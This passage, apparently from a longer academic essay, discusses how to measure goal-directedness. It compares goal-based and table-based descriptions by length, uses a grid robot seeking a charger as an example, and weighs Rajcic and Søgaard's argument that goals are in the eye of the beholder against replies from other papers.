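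The goal is shorter to describe, since specifying π takes two numbers and specifying a table of transitions takes six. By a standard rule of thumb, stating a number precisely enough to predict $n$ steps takes about ½ ln $n$ nats, so the table's four extra numbers add about 2 ln $n$ nats. For the three-state chain, encoding each step takes 0.073 fewer nats with the table than with the goal, so the table gives the shorter total description after about 135 steps.

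### One target in many environments

A goal description helps most when one short goal accounts for behavior in many environments. For example, a robot might move on a grid of 100 squares, always taking a shortest route to a charger on one of them. A table of its move from each square takes 200 bits, at two bits per move. Naming the charger's square takes only about 7 bits, but predicting moves from the goal also requires a planner, which might take 2,000 bits. If the robot stays in one layout of walls, the table is much shorter than the goal and planner together.

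If we rearrange the walls 50 times, keeping the charger on the same square, the tables grow to 10,000 bits, while the goal and planner still take about 2,007. The goal and planner are shorter from the eleventh layout on. They also predict what the robot will do in a layout we haven't tried, which the tables can't do. But a stationary record comes from a single environment, so it can't show this advantage.

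A device program that contained a planner would handle all the layouts too, but it would also have to represent the charger as a target, so it doesn't count against the robot's goal. McGregor and colleagues likewise treat mechanistic and goal-based descriptions as two kinds of explanation of the same behavior, not as competing hypotheses.

This criterion also handles the marble better than the recovery test did. A description in terms of gravity and friction is as short as "it seeks the lowest point" and covers as many bowl shapes, but it also predicts the marble's path. It still works in a bowl with two hollows, where the marble may settle in the higher one. The heated room and the cellar still get the same verdict, because their temperatures respond to the weather in the same way. Someone who attributes goals only for their predictive value would have to accept that verdict.

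### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. If several interpretations predict equally well, as Dennett's approach allows, we can't treat one of them as the system's real goal.

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's less damaging examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They think that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we model the case, because random behavior is as good as any other. But if every choice leads to the same utility, maximum entropy goal-directedness is zero for every policy, which seems the right answer.

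Their argument about how precisely to specify a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the observed behavior may fit both versions. An experiment illustrates the problem: MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a grid in which the goal covered between one and four squares. As the goal became larger and easier to reach, the policies' scores for that goal fell. But the scores stayed high when the algorithm selected the utility function instead of being given one, because an optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so those squares seem to be its whole goal.

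Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system could settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at identifying the task. This shows that a goal may be hard to read off a system's weights, but not that the activations of a running network would be equally uninformative. They also argue that goals may depend partly on the world outside the system, and that measuring goals becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another. They propose observing agents in realistic simulations instead, though they accept that the existing measures may be useful in suitable settings.

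One reply is that a goal can be real without being perfectly specific. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of someone who arrives at the office without a keycard and says it is at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes the card is in the bedroom, in the cupboard or on a flat surface somewhere. But this still differs from believing it is in the car. Similarly, we may be unable to tell whether a mouse wants cheese or food in general, and still have good evidence that it isn't trying to reach the water bowl.

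*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it can't be an objective feature of a system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and restricts genuine agency to systems capable of the highest. If everyone agreed on the classes, whether a system could count as an agent would no longer depend on the observer. But the objection only points out a drawback of the observer-dependent view, without showing that the view is wrong.

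*The Veto Variable* (2026) instead accepts that measures are relative to a set of candidate goals, and argues that they at least make the interpretation explicit. This seems the best reply. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but observers who choose the same frame agree about which of two cars is faster. Two observers who agree on the grid, the balloons and the models will also agree that the object running in circles is a device and the one heading for a balloon is an agent. The triviality objection would apply only if every system were classified the same way within a frame, as every ergodic process is under the regime definition.
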